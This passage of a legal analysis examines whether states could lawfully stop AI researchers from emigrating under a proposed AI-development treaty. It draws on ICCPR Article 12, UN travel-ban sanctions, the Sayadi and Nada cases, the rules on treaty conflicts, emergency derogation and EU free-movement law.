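### Evidence that the rules change behaviour

The Chinese chip companies provide the most direct evidence. People stopped doing certain work soon after Washington restricted it, apparently without any arrests. One YMTC engineer, quoted by Fudzilla, said that some of the departing Americans had been key to its technical breakthroughs. But the reports date from the first weeks and rely heavily on unnamed sources. They do not establish how many people left, so a consultancy's claim in Semiconductor Digest of "mass withdrawals" is hard to check. They also do not show whether those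 who resigned went home, or whether their Chinese colleagues had already learned what they knew.

There is even less evidence about the effects of the other rules. Some of the Americans in the Emirates left when DarkMatter took over, but they may have had reasons other than the missing licence. The director of national intelligence must tell Congress each year how many former staff work for foreign governments, which could in time show a trend, but the law does not require the director to publish the figures. Prosecutions are a poor measure because they involve only people who went ahead and were caught, not those who turned down foreign jobs because of the rules.

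Economists have better data on non-competes. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when a new antitrust law repealed an old ban. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 percent less often than inventors in comparable states. But Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that the change also drove inventors, especially the most productive, to states that did not enforce non-competes. The effect across national borders would probably be smaller, because emigrating is much harder than moving between American states. Still, the Michigan findings suggest that restricting job changes can encourage the departures a government wants to prevent.

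### Punishing someone who has already left

All these controls are hard to enforce against people who stay abroad. American police cannot arrest an engineer in Shenzhen, and the state can punish them only if they come home, hold assets it can seize, or enter a country willing to extradite them. Gerald Brown, a retired US Air Force major and former F-35 instructor, went to China in December 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former US Air Force Major Accused of Training Chinese Pilots* (2026). The authorities arrested him in Indiana in February 2026, the month he returned. If the allegations are true, the licensing rule did not stop him from training pilots during his roughly two years in China.

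Extradition is slow even between close allies. The United States accuses Daniel Duggan, a former Marine pilot, of training Chinese military pilots in South Africa between 2010 and 2012, which he denies. He had moved to Australia and given up his American citizenship, according to ABC News' *Australia approves extradition of ex-US Marine for allegedly training Chinese pilots*. Australian police arrested him in October 2022 at Washington's request. The attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024, and a judge rejected his appeal in April 2026, as the Associated Press' *Australian judge rejects US Marine pilot’s appeal against extradition to US* (2026) reported. In December 2026, officers took him from prison to Sydney airport, but Australia suspended the extradition at the last minute, according to the French news agency AFP's *L’Australie bloque l’extradition d’un ancien Marine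 vers les États-Unis* (2026).

China has no extradition treaty with the United States, so Washington could not have counted on even this much if Duggan had stayed in China. Extradition treaties also usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which would make it hard to extradite people for breaking a new restriction on AI work that only some countries had adopted. The threat is even weaker against foreign staff, because a Chinese researcher who leaves an American laboratory for Shanghai may never need to go back.

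A state that can't enforce its controls abroad can sometimes put pressure on the foreign employer instead. The Chinese companies Naura and YMTC are beyond the reach of American police, but they took Americans off restricted work, probably to avoid further sanctions. A military laboratory that buys nothing from the United States would have less reason to cooperate.

The threat of punishment at home is still serious for a citizen who hopes to return. They may have parents, property and a pension there, and a conviction would end most careers in government or defence. Waiting abroad does not necessarily help, since police arrested Duggan about ten years after the alleged training. An engineer who broke the rules might have to miss family funerals and avoid every country that extradites to the United States. Brown and the Australian reservist both went home despite the risk. They may not have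 expected to be arrested, but their return suggests how strongly people want to be able to go home. These controls should therefore work better on someone considering a few well-paid years abroad than on someone who emigrates permanently with their family.

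## United Nations travel bans and the conflict between treaties

Foreign-work controls become much less effective once an expert has settled abroad, so governments might agree by treaty that each will keep its own experts at home. Their duties would then conflict, because Article 12 of the ICCPR forbids most exit bans. An ordinary treaty cannot release governments from that article. A UN Security Council resolution might, because duties under the UN Charter take priority over those in other treaties, but lawyers disagree about how far that priority applies to human rights.

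### Travel bans on weapons scientists

The Security Council already restricts the travel of some strategic technologists through its sanctions on Iran and North Korea, which name people involved in nuclear and missile programmes. In 2007 the Council listed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a senior Iranian defence scientist, in the annex to a resolution. In 2009 the sanctions committee for North Korea added Ri Hong-sop, a former director of the Yongbyon nuclear research centre. All fifteen Council members sit on such a committee. The committee for al-Qaeda sanctions decides by consensus, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), so a single member can keep a person on the list.

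Security Council Resolution 1718 of 2006 requires every state to stop listed North Koreans, and their family members, from entering or crossing its territory. The Council was more cautious with Iran, and in 2006 only asked states to be vigilant about the people it had named. It made the ban compulsory for some of them in 2008 and for the rest in 2010. Under both sets of sanctions, no state has to turn away its own nationals, and a sanctions committee can permit individual trips for humanitarian or religious reasons, or because they would serve the resolution's aims.

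A listed scientist can ask to come off the list through a UN office called the focal point, which passes the request to the governments concerned. People on the al-Qaeda list have had a better procedure since 2009, when the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine their cases. The ombudsperson does not examine cases from the Iranian or North Korean lists.

These bans keep people out of other countries but do not require Iran or North Korea to stop anyone from leaving. Article 12 gives nobody a right to enter a foreign country, so France does not breach it by turning away an Iranian physicist. For experts elsewhere who might help North Korea, the Council adopted a separate foreign-work control. Resolution 1718 requires states to prevent their nationals from giving North Korea technical training, advice or assistance for its weapons programmes. The Council did not require states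 to stop their engineers from leaving, even where nuclear weapons were concerned.

The Council came closer to an exit control in Resolution 2178 of 2014, on foreign terrorist fighters. It required states to make it a crime for their nationals to travel abroad, or try to, in order to commit terrorist acts or to give or receive terrorist training. The resolution is a poor precedent for stopping people from leaving because of what they know, since the offence depends on the purpose of the journey, which prosecutors have to prove. The resolution also reaffirmed that measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law.

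### The restored sanctions on Iran

The Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iran under the nuclear agreement of 2015, but kept a mechanism for restoring them, known as snapback. If a party to the agreement complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto could help to restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. Covington's *Reimposition of UN mandated sanctions against Iran* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that they did not need the approval of Russia or China, and that all UN members now have to put the measures back into national law.

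UN sanctions on Iran returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, according to a UN note quoted in Iran International's *UN says reinstated Iran sanctions target 43 individuals, 78 entities* (2025). Nichols's *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025) reported that the measures include travel bans. Britain has complied in full, at least on paper. The UK government's *UK reimposes UN sanctions on Iran* (2025) announced 121 designations, which matches the UN total of 43 individuals and 78 entities.

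Russia argues that the sanctions have no legal basis because the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor compliance, although eleven members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The mandate was due to end on 26 September. The sanctions themselves remain in force, according to i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026). Russia had already ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea with a veto in 2024, according to Kenyon's *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (2026).

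A listed Iranian engineer should therefore be unable to enter Britain but might still be admitted to Russia, and no UN panel would report the breach. Snapback restored the sanctions over a permanent member's objection, but it could not make that member enforce them.

### Sayadi and Vinck v. Belgium

The best-known rulings on UN travel bans involve people suspected of links to al-Qaeda, none of whom held valuable technical secrets. The rulings matter here because in each case a government argued in its defense that it was only carrying out UN orders.

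Belgium opened a criminal investigation into two of its citizens, Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, in September 2002. It soon gave the UN information about them, and in January 2003 the UN sanctions committee put them on the al-Qaeda list. Other countries then had to refuse them entry, so they could hardly leave Belgium. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to ask for their removal from the list. The government did so, but the committee kept them on it, and the criminal case was dismissed.

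The couple complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which decided the case in October 2008. The Committee accepted that Belgium had no power to take the names off the list, but held it responsible for the listing because it had passed the names on before hearing the couple. It found a violation of Article 12, reasoning that the failed investigation and Belgium's own requests for removal showed that the ban was not necessary for national security or public order. It also found an unlawful attack on the couple's honour and reputation.

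The Human Rights Committee said it was reviewing Belgium's actions, whatever the source of Belgium's obligations, and did not decide whether the Council's orders outranked the ICCPR. Milanovic (2009), in *The human rights committee's views in Sayadi v. Belgium*, called the decision "a missed opportunity". The criticism is fair, because Belgium could not have let the sanctions lapse without disobeying the Council, and the decision did not explain which duty should have prevailed.

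Belgium had to do all it could to get the names removed, publish its requests for removal, compensate the couple and prevent similar violations. The sanctions committee removed the names in July 2009. When the UN Human Rights Committee reviewed Belgium's record in 2010, Belgium could not provide the information the Committee had requested about compensation, and it had no mechanism for carrying out the Committee's decisions.

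Belgium's case was weak because it had supplied the couple's names and then concluded that the couple should not be on the list. A government that still considered a person dangerous would have a stronger case. But the decision would count against a government that nominated its own researchers for an international no-travel list and then blamed the list for their confinement.

### Nada v. Switzerland

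Youssef Nada, an Italian and Egyptian businessman born in 1931, had lived since 1970 in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland and a lake. The sanctions committee listed him in November 2001 at the request of the United States. For a time he crossed the border on a special permit, but a UN monitoring group objected, and the Swiss authorities withdrew the permit in October 2003. He could then no longer visit even the rest of Italy, because leaving the enclave meant entering Switzerland, which had banned him.

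Swiss prosecutors closed their investigation of Nada in May 2005 because they found the accusations unsubstantiated. He asked the government to lift the sanctions, but it replied that it could not while his name remained on the UN list. In 2007 Switzerland's Federal Court agreed with the government, although it called his position "tantamount to house arrest". Officials twice offered him permission to travel, once for one day and once for two, but he used neither, saying the time was too short for a man of his age. In July 2008 the sanctions committee rejected an Italian request to remove him from the list. It removed him in September 2009.

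Nada had meanwhile complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Switzerland has not ratified Protocol 4, which protects the right to leave a country, so he invoked the right to private and family life instead. The Swiss government argued that the Security Council's resolutions bound it and that the Court could not hold it responsible for obeying them.

The Court unanimously disagreed in 2012. It acknowledged that the Council had clearly ordered states to stop listed people from entering or crossing their territory. But it found that Switzerland still had latitude, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", in carrying out the order. Switzerland could have done more to accommodate Nada's age, health and unusual place of residence. It had also taken more than four years to tell the sanctions committee that its investigation had found nothing, and the committee removed him from its list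 within weeks of hearing this. The Court also found that he had no effective remedy, because no Swiss court would examine whether the ban respected his rights.

This allowed the Court to avoid deciding which obligation ranked higher. UK Human Rights Blog's *When the UN breach human rights… who wins?* (2012) said that the Court had "dodged" the question. Several judges had similar doubts. Nicolas Bratza and two colleagues found no latitude in the resolution's wording and would have based the judgment on Switzerland's failure to press for relief within the UN system. Their explanation is more convincing, because only the sanctions committee could grant exemptions for anything other than court proceedings. It also gives governments a usable rule. A state that has to apply an international ban must look for every permitted exception and pass on evidence in the person's favour.

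Nada asked for no damages, and the Court awarded him 30,000 euros in costs. By then he had been free to cross the border for nearly three years.

### When two treaties conflict

A government could usually comply with both an AI treaty and the ICCPR. Courts and lawyers presume that states do not mean to contradict their existing obligations, and read treaties as consistent where they can. If an AI treaty required its members to stop the spread of certain know-how, they could comply by using licences and controls on foreign work. The treaty would therefore not excuse a government that chose to impose an exit ban. The two treaties would conflict only if the AI treaty required members to stop people from leaving in circumstances where Article 12 of the ICCPR forbids it.

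Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for successive treaties on the same subject. If all the parties to an earlier treaty also join the later one, the earlier treaty applies only where the two are compatible. Over 170 states have joined the ICCPR, and a new treaty among willing governments would include only some of them. The new treaty would then prevail between states that belong to both, while the ICCPR would still govern their relations with states that had joined only the ICCPR.

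Suppose that Canada and Japan joined an AI treaty that required exit bans, and Norway did not. Under Article 30, Japan might be unable to object if Canada stopped an engineer in Toronto from leaving the country. Norway could still insist that Canada obey Article 12. More importantly, the engineer could too, by complaining to the UN Human Rights Committee, because Canada has accepted that procedure. Article 30 governs what governments owe one another. It fits human rights treaties poorly because the people those treaties protect are not parties and have not agreed to give up any rights.

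Article 41 of the Vienna Convention lets some parties to a treaty change it among themselves, but not if the change affects the other parties' rights or is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. An agreement among some states to suspend the right to leave for one profession would probably not qualify.

A government also cannot simply withdraw from the ICCPR. North Korea tried to in August 1997, after criticism at the UN of its human rights record. The UN Secretary-General's office replied that withdrawal did not appear possible unless every other party agreed. The UN Human Rights Committee went further that December, stating in General Comment No. 26 that international law does not permit a party to leave. The ICCPR has no withdrawal clause, and the Committee considered this deliberate because the drafters included one in the Optional Protocol on individual complaints. It also reasoned that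 the rights belong to the people living in a country, who keep them when its government changes.

North Korea later resumed submitting reports under the ICCPR, which suggests that its withdrawal had no lasting effect. The rule against withdrawal would also prevent a democracy from leaving the ICCPR and rejoining with a new reservation to Article 12. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, lets a state withdraw on six months' notice. A European government could leave the Strasbourg court's jurisdiction this way, but the ICCPR would still require it to respect the right to leave.

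The parties could amend the ICCPR, but an amendment needs approval by the UN General Assembly and acceptance by two-thirds of the parties. Governments that wanted exit bans would find it easier to justify each ban under Article 12(3). A treaty could help them by providing evidence that many states regarded a technology as dangerous, but it would not prove that stopping a particular person from leaving was necessary.

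### What a Security Council resolution would add

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Article 103 provides that if their Charter duties conflict with their duties under any other treaty, the Charter duties "shall prevail". An ordinary AI treaty would not have this priority, even if its members called it essential to international security or registered it with the UN. If the Council ordered all states to impose the same exit bans, governments could argue that the order displaced Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The order would also bind states that had refused to join the treaty.

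The priority of Council decisions also has support beyond the text of Article 103. In a 1992 dispute over the suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, the International Court of Justice held that a Council resolution prevailed over Libya's rights under an aviation treaty. A study group of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, reported in 2006 that this view was widely accepted. But the court's ruling was provisional, and the aviation treaty did not concern human rights.

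To override Article 12, a resolution would also have to state explicitly that governments must stop certain people from leaving. In *Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom* (2011), Britain had interned a man in Iraq under a resolution that authorised "all necessary measures" for security. The European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend to make states violate fundamental rights, and said it would expect clear language if the Council did. It found that the resolution had not obliged Britain to intern him. By the same reasoning, a resolution that urged states to prevent the loss of AI expertise would leave Article 12 in place.

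The Security Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, and then secure nine votes without a veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Most leading AI companies are in the United States or China, so either government could block an order that harmed its industry. If both wanted the order, Russia could still veto it or demand something in return. A treaty's members would find a Council resolution most useful when a permanent member was recruiting their experts, but the veto makes a resolution least likely in that case.

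The veto would also make such an order hard to end, because any permanent member could block the repeal of exit bans that had no expiry date, even if most governments thought the danger had passed. The scientists would then face the kind of open-ended restriction that the UN Human Rights Committee condemned in González del Río v. Peru. An expiry date would avoid this, because renewing the bans would require a new vote.

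### How far Article 103 reaches into human rights

Switzerland's Federal Court took the broadest view of Article 103 when it dismissed Nada's appeal. It held that the Council's orders prevail over the ICCPR and the European Convention unless they breach a peremptory norm, a rule that states may never set aside. Its examples included the bans on torture and slavery. A lower court of the European Union had reasoned similarly in 2005. Freedom to leave is unlikely to be a peremptory norm, since states may restrict it in ordinary times and suspend it in emergencies. Under the Swiss court's reading, a clear Council order could therefore override Article 12.

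Giorgio Malinverni, a Swiss judge who wrote a separate opinion in *Nada*, thought this gave the Council too much power. The Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes, which include respect for human rights, and obliges members to carry out its decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". He also suggested treating resolutions as a kind of secondary legislation, which would not have the Charter's full priority over human rights treaties. He cited the legal scholar Constance Grewe, who argued that national and European courts may review the implementation of sanctions as long as the UN offers no comparable protection.

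The two sides disagree mainly about who may decide that the Council has gone too far. The Federal Court accepted that the Charter binds the Council to respect human rights, but it denied that a state could disobey the Council for violating them, because the sanctions would break down if each country's courts could suspend them. This is a serious concern for an AI treaty too, since a single member that let experts leave could undermine the rest. But people on a sanctions list may have only national courts to go to, and in Nada's case the sanctions system took more than four years to act on the finding that he had done nothing wrong.

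In *Kadi* (2008), a case about frozen assets, the European Union's highest court annulled the EU regulation that carried out the sanctions because the people affected had no means of challenging them. The court said its ruling did not question the resolution's priority in international law. In 2009 a Canadian judge held that Canada had violated the rights of Abousfian Abdelrazik, a citizen stranded in its embassy in Khartoum, by using the sanctions to keep him from coming home. The following year Britain's Supreme Court found that ministers had exceeded their powers in freezing suspects' assets.

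Under this approach, a government may have to choose between disobeying its own courts and disobeying the Council. Some judges have also criticized it. In *Al-Dulimi v. Switzerland* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland should have checked that a man's listing was not arbitrary before confiscating his assets. Judge Angelika Nussberger dissented. She thought that interpreting resolutions to fit human rights had been convincing in *Al-Jedda* and arguable in *Nada*, but that the majority had gone beyond what the text allowed.

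A national court's power over its own government may matter more to an AI expert stopped at an airport than which treaty ranks higher. A European government would probably have to let a judge examine why the expert was on the travel ban list, even if the Security Council had ordered the ban.

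## Whether a treaty restricting AI development could lawfully keep experts from leaving

No government has signed a treaty restricting AI development, so the only texts are proposals. Unless such a treaty required exit bans, a member state that stopped an expert from leaving would have to meet the ordinary conditions in Article 12(3) of the ICCPR.

### What the proposals ask of researchers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until it can be built safely. In November 2025, its governance team published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would form a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban large training runs, keep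 AI chips in monitored buildings and prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The draft has no clause on whether researchers may leave a country, but Article X requires members to prevent retaliation against whistleblowers, including "restriction of movement", and to offer them asylum and safe-conduct travel documents. A government that banned its AI experts from leaving would therefore need an exception for whistleblowers, who might have to identify themselves to the authorities to use it.

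Under the draft, each member would punish prohibited research, and a national agency would keep in contact with people working in neighbouring fields. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and monitor where former AI researchers work. A ministry might well learn that an engineer had accepted a job abroad, but the draft gives it no power to stop the engineer from leaving. Article XII mentions visa bans as a way to put pressure on those developing superintelligence, but these restrict entry to a country, not departure from it.

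In a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI says that members "will rightly worry" about researchers moving to those states. It proposes to discourage travel to "rogue states", fund safer research by former AI developers, and make people who continue dangerous work abroad liable to arrest. It also says that the duty not to assist prohibited research still applies to people who go abroad. But the relevant paragraph of Article VIII binds governments, and Article IX refers to penalties for "domestic" researchers. Each member would therefore have to extend its own law to work done abroad, as American and Australian foreign-work laws already do.

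A later study, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026), lists 28 ways to check or support compliance, including whistleblowing, lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors employees' computers. None of them restricts travel either. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

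Other plans rely on trade, such as the one eva b describes, in which a coalition of middle powers would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. In July 2026, Fortune reported on a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development.

In questions reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball asks supporters of a pause whether the United States would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers to stop them from joining ventures elsewhere. He notes that such controls are common in autocracies. MIRI's proposals would discourage these moves and punish the work, but they do not specify what a government may do if an expert still decides to leave.

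### An engineer with an offer from abroad

Suppose Canada has joined a treaty like MIRI's. An engineer in Toronto who has trained frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, receives a job offer from a company in a state outside the treaty. The Canadian government could ban everyone on a list of AI experts from leaving, require them to get approval for every trip abroad, forbid them to do restricted AI work in non-member states, or ask a judge for a temporary order against this engineer. The table applies the conditions of Article 12(3) to each measure.

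| Condition | Ban on a listed class | Approval for every trip | Ban on restricted work | Judge's temporary order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Possible, if a statute defines the class | Possible, if a statute limits officials' discretion | Possible, if a statute defines the work | Strong, if a statute sets the test |
| Permitted aim | National security, but not for everyone listed | National security, but not for most holidays | National security | National security, if the evidence shows a danger |
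| Suited to the aim | Weak for people who plan no prohibited work | Partial, since a traveller may not return | Good, except against someone leaving for good | Good, if the job requires the person to be there |
| Mildest measure that works | No | Probably not | Probably | Only if a work ban would fail |
| Proportionate to the interest | No | Probably not | Probably | Possibly, for a short period |
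| Respects other rights | Doubtful, especially for families | Doubtful, for the same reason | Must allow for free expression | Requires a fair hearing |

A precise legal basis may be hard to achieve. MIRI's draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits of restricted research immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. An engineer who was free to travel one day could be barred from leaving the next. A Canadian statute could avoid this by requiring each change to be published and delaying its effect on travel and criminal liability, though the delay would weaken the emergency power.

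The government would also have to be clear about its aim. Scher and colleagues want mainly to prevent human extinction, but they also mention mass unemployment as a reason to halt AI. National security covers preventing extinction, but it would not cover keeping engineers at home to protect Canadian jobs.

The class ban has the weakest case. It could keep people from leaving solely because of what they know, which is not a sufficient reason even for holders of state secrets. It is also hard to decide whom the class should include. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that the main chip companies employ about a million people, and that tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If the ban covered only the smallest of these groups, and one in a hundred of them intended to do prohibited work abroad, it would keep 4,950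 people without that intention from leaving in order to stop 50.

The UN Human Rights Committee gives the need for a permit to travel within a country as an example of a restriction that fails the test. Requiring prior approval for every foreign trip raises the same objection, even though it looks milder because officials can say yes. Canada could improve its position by requiring approval only for trips to non-member states, as Taiwan does for mainland China, but the engineer could then fly to a member state and continue from there.

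Banning the work would leave the engineer free to emigrate, so Article 12 of the ICCPR would hardly apply unless officials enforced the ban at the border. Cancelling the engineer's passport or demanding proof of future employment at the airport would turn the ban into a restriction on leaving. The law would also have to respect freedom of expression under Article 19, because MIRI's draft lists teaching and publishing among the forbidden kinds of assistance.

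### What a judge would need to see

Of the three exit bans, only a temporary order has a realistic chance of passing the test. The government would need evidence about the job and the engineer's intentions. A signed contract to do prohibited research, together with messages in which the engineer promised to ignore the work ban and never return, would be strong initial evidence. An offer to develop medical imaging software in the same country would not be enough, even if the engineer had the skills for more dangerous work.

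The judge would also need reasons to think that milder measures would fail. MIRI itself proposes one such measure, paying AI developers to do safer work. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. A government that had shut down the engineer's field and offered nothing in its place would struggle to argue that only an exit ban could work.

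Suppose the judge bars the engineer from leaving for six months, with an appeal and a duty to consider family emergencies. The time limit protects the engineer but also exposes a weakness in the government's case, because the engineer's skill will outlast the order, as Qian Xuesen's did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A short order might therefore protect recent methods, but a government worried about general skill would want to renew it repeatedly.

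MIRI's draft would make that problem worse because the treaty would have no end date. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for relaxing the limits. That period would give judges a date for reconsidering the whole policy, but each order stopping someone from leaving would still need evidence about the person it restricts. A six-month ban meant to disrupt a particular recruitment effort, or to give export controls on chips time to take effect, would be easier to justify than a six-month ban imposed because the treaty was still in force.

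### Whether keeping the engineer at home would reduce the danger

Someone who knows AI secrets can send them abroad without leaving the country, as Arkady Bartik could have done with rocket secrets. Scher notes that many algorithmic secrets are small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and an engineer could put one in a short email.

Skill is harder to send, and few people have frontier-level skill, so one person's departure could matter. Chip controls would not entirely remove this danger. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two major AI models could be developed with the capacity of fewer than eight high-end chips. A small team could therefore continue useful research even if its government could not buy a large data centre, though the team would need more computing power to test its results at scale.

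The engineer could also work for the company from Toronto. MIRI's drafters expect such arrangements, since they discuss a company in one country hiring someone in a second to operate chips in a third. But remote work does not fully answer the case for an exit ban, because Canadian police could investigate and arrest an engineer in Toronto far more easily than one who had moved abroad. The ban would then be useful mainly for keeping the engineer within reach of monitoring and prosecution, as Israel can argue about Mordechai Vanunu. That would make the ban better suited to its purpose, but the judge would also have to count the surveillance as part of the burden it imposes.

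Automating AI research weakens the case for keeping experts from leaving. AI systems now do a growing share of this research, and they are much easier to copy than an engineer. Scher argues that once AI can do the research, "only compute is needed", meaning computing power. An outside company that had both the chips and a capable AI system might then gain little from hiring the engineer. The engineer would matter most to a company that had chips but no AI system able to do the research, so the government would have to find out what the engineer's prospective employer already had.

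Supporters of an exit ban can reply that the potential harm is so great that even a small reduction in risk justifies holding someone. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. A judge balancing the engineer's freedom against public safety should consider the scale of that harm, which may justify acting on less certainty than a commercial secret would. But the judge would still need evidence that this engineer would do prohibited work, that the work would make a difference, and that the ban would prevent it. Without that requirement, the same argument would justify holding every chip designer and programmer whose help might matter.

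The government therefore has a serious case for stopping an engineer from leaving if the engineer is about to join a project that lacks exactly that expertise and would be hard to reach after leaving. The mere possibility that someone could join such a project one day is a poor reason to stop them.

### A feared disaster as an emergency

A government that could not meet the ordinary test might declare an emergency and suspend Article 12 by derogation. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. A government that accepted this could argue that AI threatens the life of the nation more seriously than most wars do.

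A treaty member would not have to wait for a disaster before derogating from the right to leave. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, even though nobody had yet carried out a comparable attack in Britain when the government derogated. The court said that states need not wait for disaster to strike. It also accepted Britain's assessment although no other European government had derogated, which a treaty member could cite to answer the objection that states outside the treaty saw no emergency.

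However, the danger in that case was imminent. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984, say that emergency measures must address an actual or imminent danger and not merely "an apprehension of potential danger". They do not bind states, but they express the usual understanding of Article 4 of the ICCPR. Credible intelligence that a laboratory abroad was weeks away from a dangerous training run would meet this standard much better than a forecast that superintelligence might arrive someday.

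Duration is another difficulty. MIRI's agreement might last for decades, while the UN Human Rights Committee says that derogations must be exceptional and temporary. The European Court, by contrast, has not explicitly required the emergency itself to be temporary. Even so, a government would struggle to defend emergency travel bans in the twentieth year of a treaty, because it would have had all that time to pass ordinary laws.

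A treaty could make an emergency easier to identify. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes an agreement that would start a pause when AI safety institutes found the risks unacceptable. Such a finding would be better evidence of an emergency than a minister's assertion. But a technology can be too dangerous to develop further even when disaster is not near, and the institutes would probably not have examined whether exit bans would help.

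Even a genuine emergency might not justify suspending Article 12. In General Comment No. 29 (2001), the UN Human Rights Committee said that the ordinary power to restrict movement is generally sufficient in a natural catastrophe or major industrial accident. The same should usually be true here. If a government had specific evidence that an engineer was about to join an imminent and dangerous project, it could probably obtain a short-term order under Article 12(3). Without that evidence, derogation under Article 4 would not help much, because each measure would still have to be strictly necessary in the situation.

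### Foreign researchers

Many of the people affected would not be citizens of the country holding them. The American think tank MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions who published at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are four years old and only a rough guide to nationality, since they show where people studied and some have since become American citizens. They still suggest that a large part of the workforce has a home country other than the United States.

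If the engineer in Toronto is an Indian citizen and India has not joined the treaty, a Canadian exit ban would prevent the engineer from going home. Claims under Article 12(4), which protects the right to enter one's own country, are usually brought against a home state that refuses entry. But its wording does not limit violations to the home state, and an exit ban would keep the engineer out of India just as a refusal of entry would. It is unclear whether the UN Human Rights Committee would accept a complaint against Canada on this ground. The engineer would have a stronger claim under the right to leave, and the judge should give great weight to the fact that the destination is home.

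A treaty could also leave foreign staff without permission to stay. A worker on an H-1B visa, a common American work permit, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change status or leave. If a treaty closed frontier research teams, many foreign engineers would have to leave just when the government wanted to keep them. The government could avoid this by granting them residence and the right to do other work. Otherwise it would be requiring people to leave while barring their departure, as American officials did with Qian.

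Restricting only foreigners would be hard to defend, even though they have more reason to leave, because a Canadian engineer with the same skills and job offer would be just as dangerous. In *A. and Others*, Britain lost because it had detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial while leaving British suspects free, although both posed a threat. In *What Really Needs a Pause*, akmaier objects more generally to AI controls that use "foreign national" as a stand-in for risk and calls for individual safeguards and strong evidence. A rule based on the destination and the work would be easier to defend, and it would not stop a Chinese researcher from returning to China if China had joined the treaty.

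Governments can also put pressure on foreigners by letting them leave but cancelling their residence permits if they do prohibited work. This is usually milder than an exit ban, but some long-term residents could challenge it as a bar on returning to their "own country". In *Nystrom v. Australia* (2011), the UN Human Rights Committee accepted that Australia was the own country of a Swedish citizen who had lived there since he was a baby. An engineer who arrived at thirty for a job would have a much weaker claim.

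### Citizens of the European Union

EU citizens have a further right under Directive 2004/38, the main EU law on free movement. Article 4 lets them leave one member state for another with a valid passport or identity card, and forbids governments from requiring an exit visa "or equivalent formality". Germany therefore could not lawfully require an engineer in Munich who is an EU citizen to get permission before each trip to France, even if it approved every request.

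This matters even if every EU country joins the AI treaty. The directive does not protect a direct flight from Munich to a country outside the EU, but the engineer could take a train to Paris and fly from there. Germany could close that route by stopping the engineer from going to France, but then the directive would apply. It could instead ask France to stop the engineer at the airport, but French officers would need their own legal basis.

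The conflict would be sharper if some EU countries stayed out. Finke assumes, for analysis, that the NATO members and China sign, which would leave out Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, the EU countries outside NATO. If the engineer's job offer came from Dublin, a German exit ban would restrict both free movement between EU countries and the EU right to work in another member state.

Article 27 of the directive allows restrictions for public security, but not for economic ends. The government must base its decision only on the person's conduct, which must pose a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. General prevention is not a valid reason for a restriction. Because having a skill is not conduct, Article 27 rules out a ban on a listed class of experts more clearly than Article 12(3) does.

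The EU's Court of Justice has applied these conditions to exit bans. In *Jipa* (2008), Romania wanted to bar one of its citizens from travelling to Belgium, which had sent him back for staying there illegally. The Court held that Romania could not rely solely on Belgium's reasons for removing him and had to assess his conduct itself. By the same reasoning, a German court could not simply defer to an AI treaty body's list.

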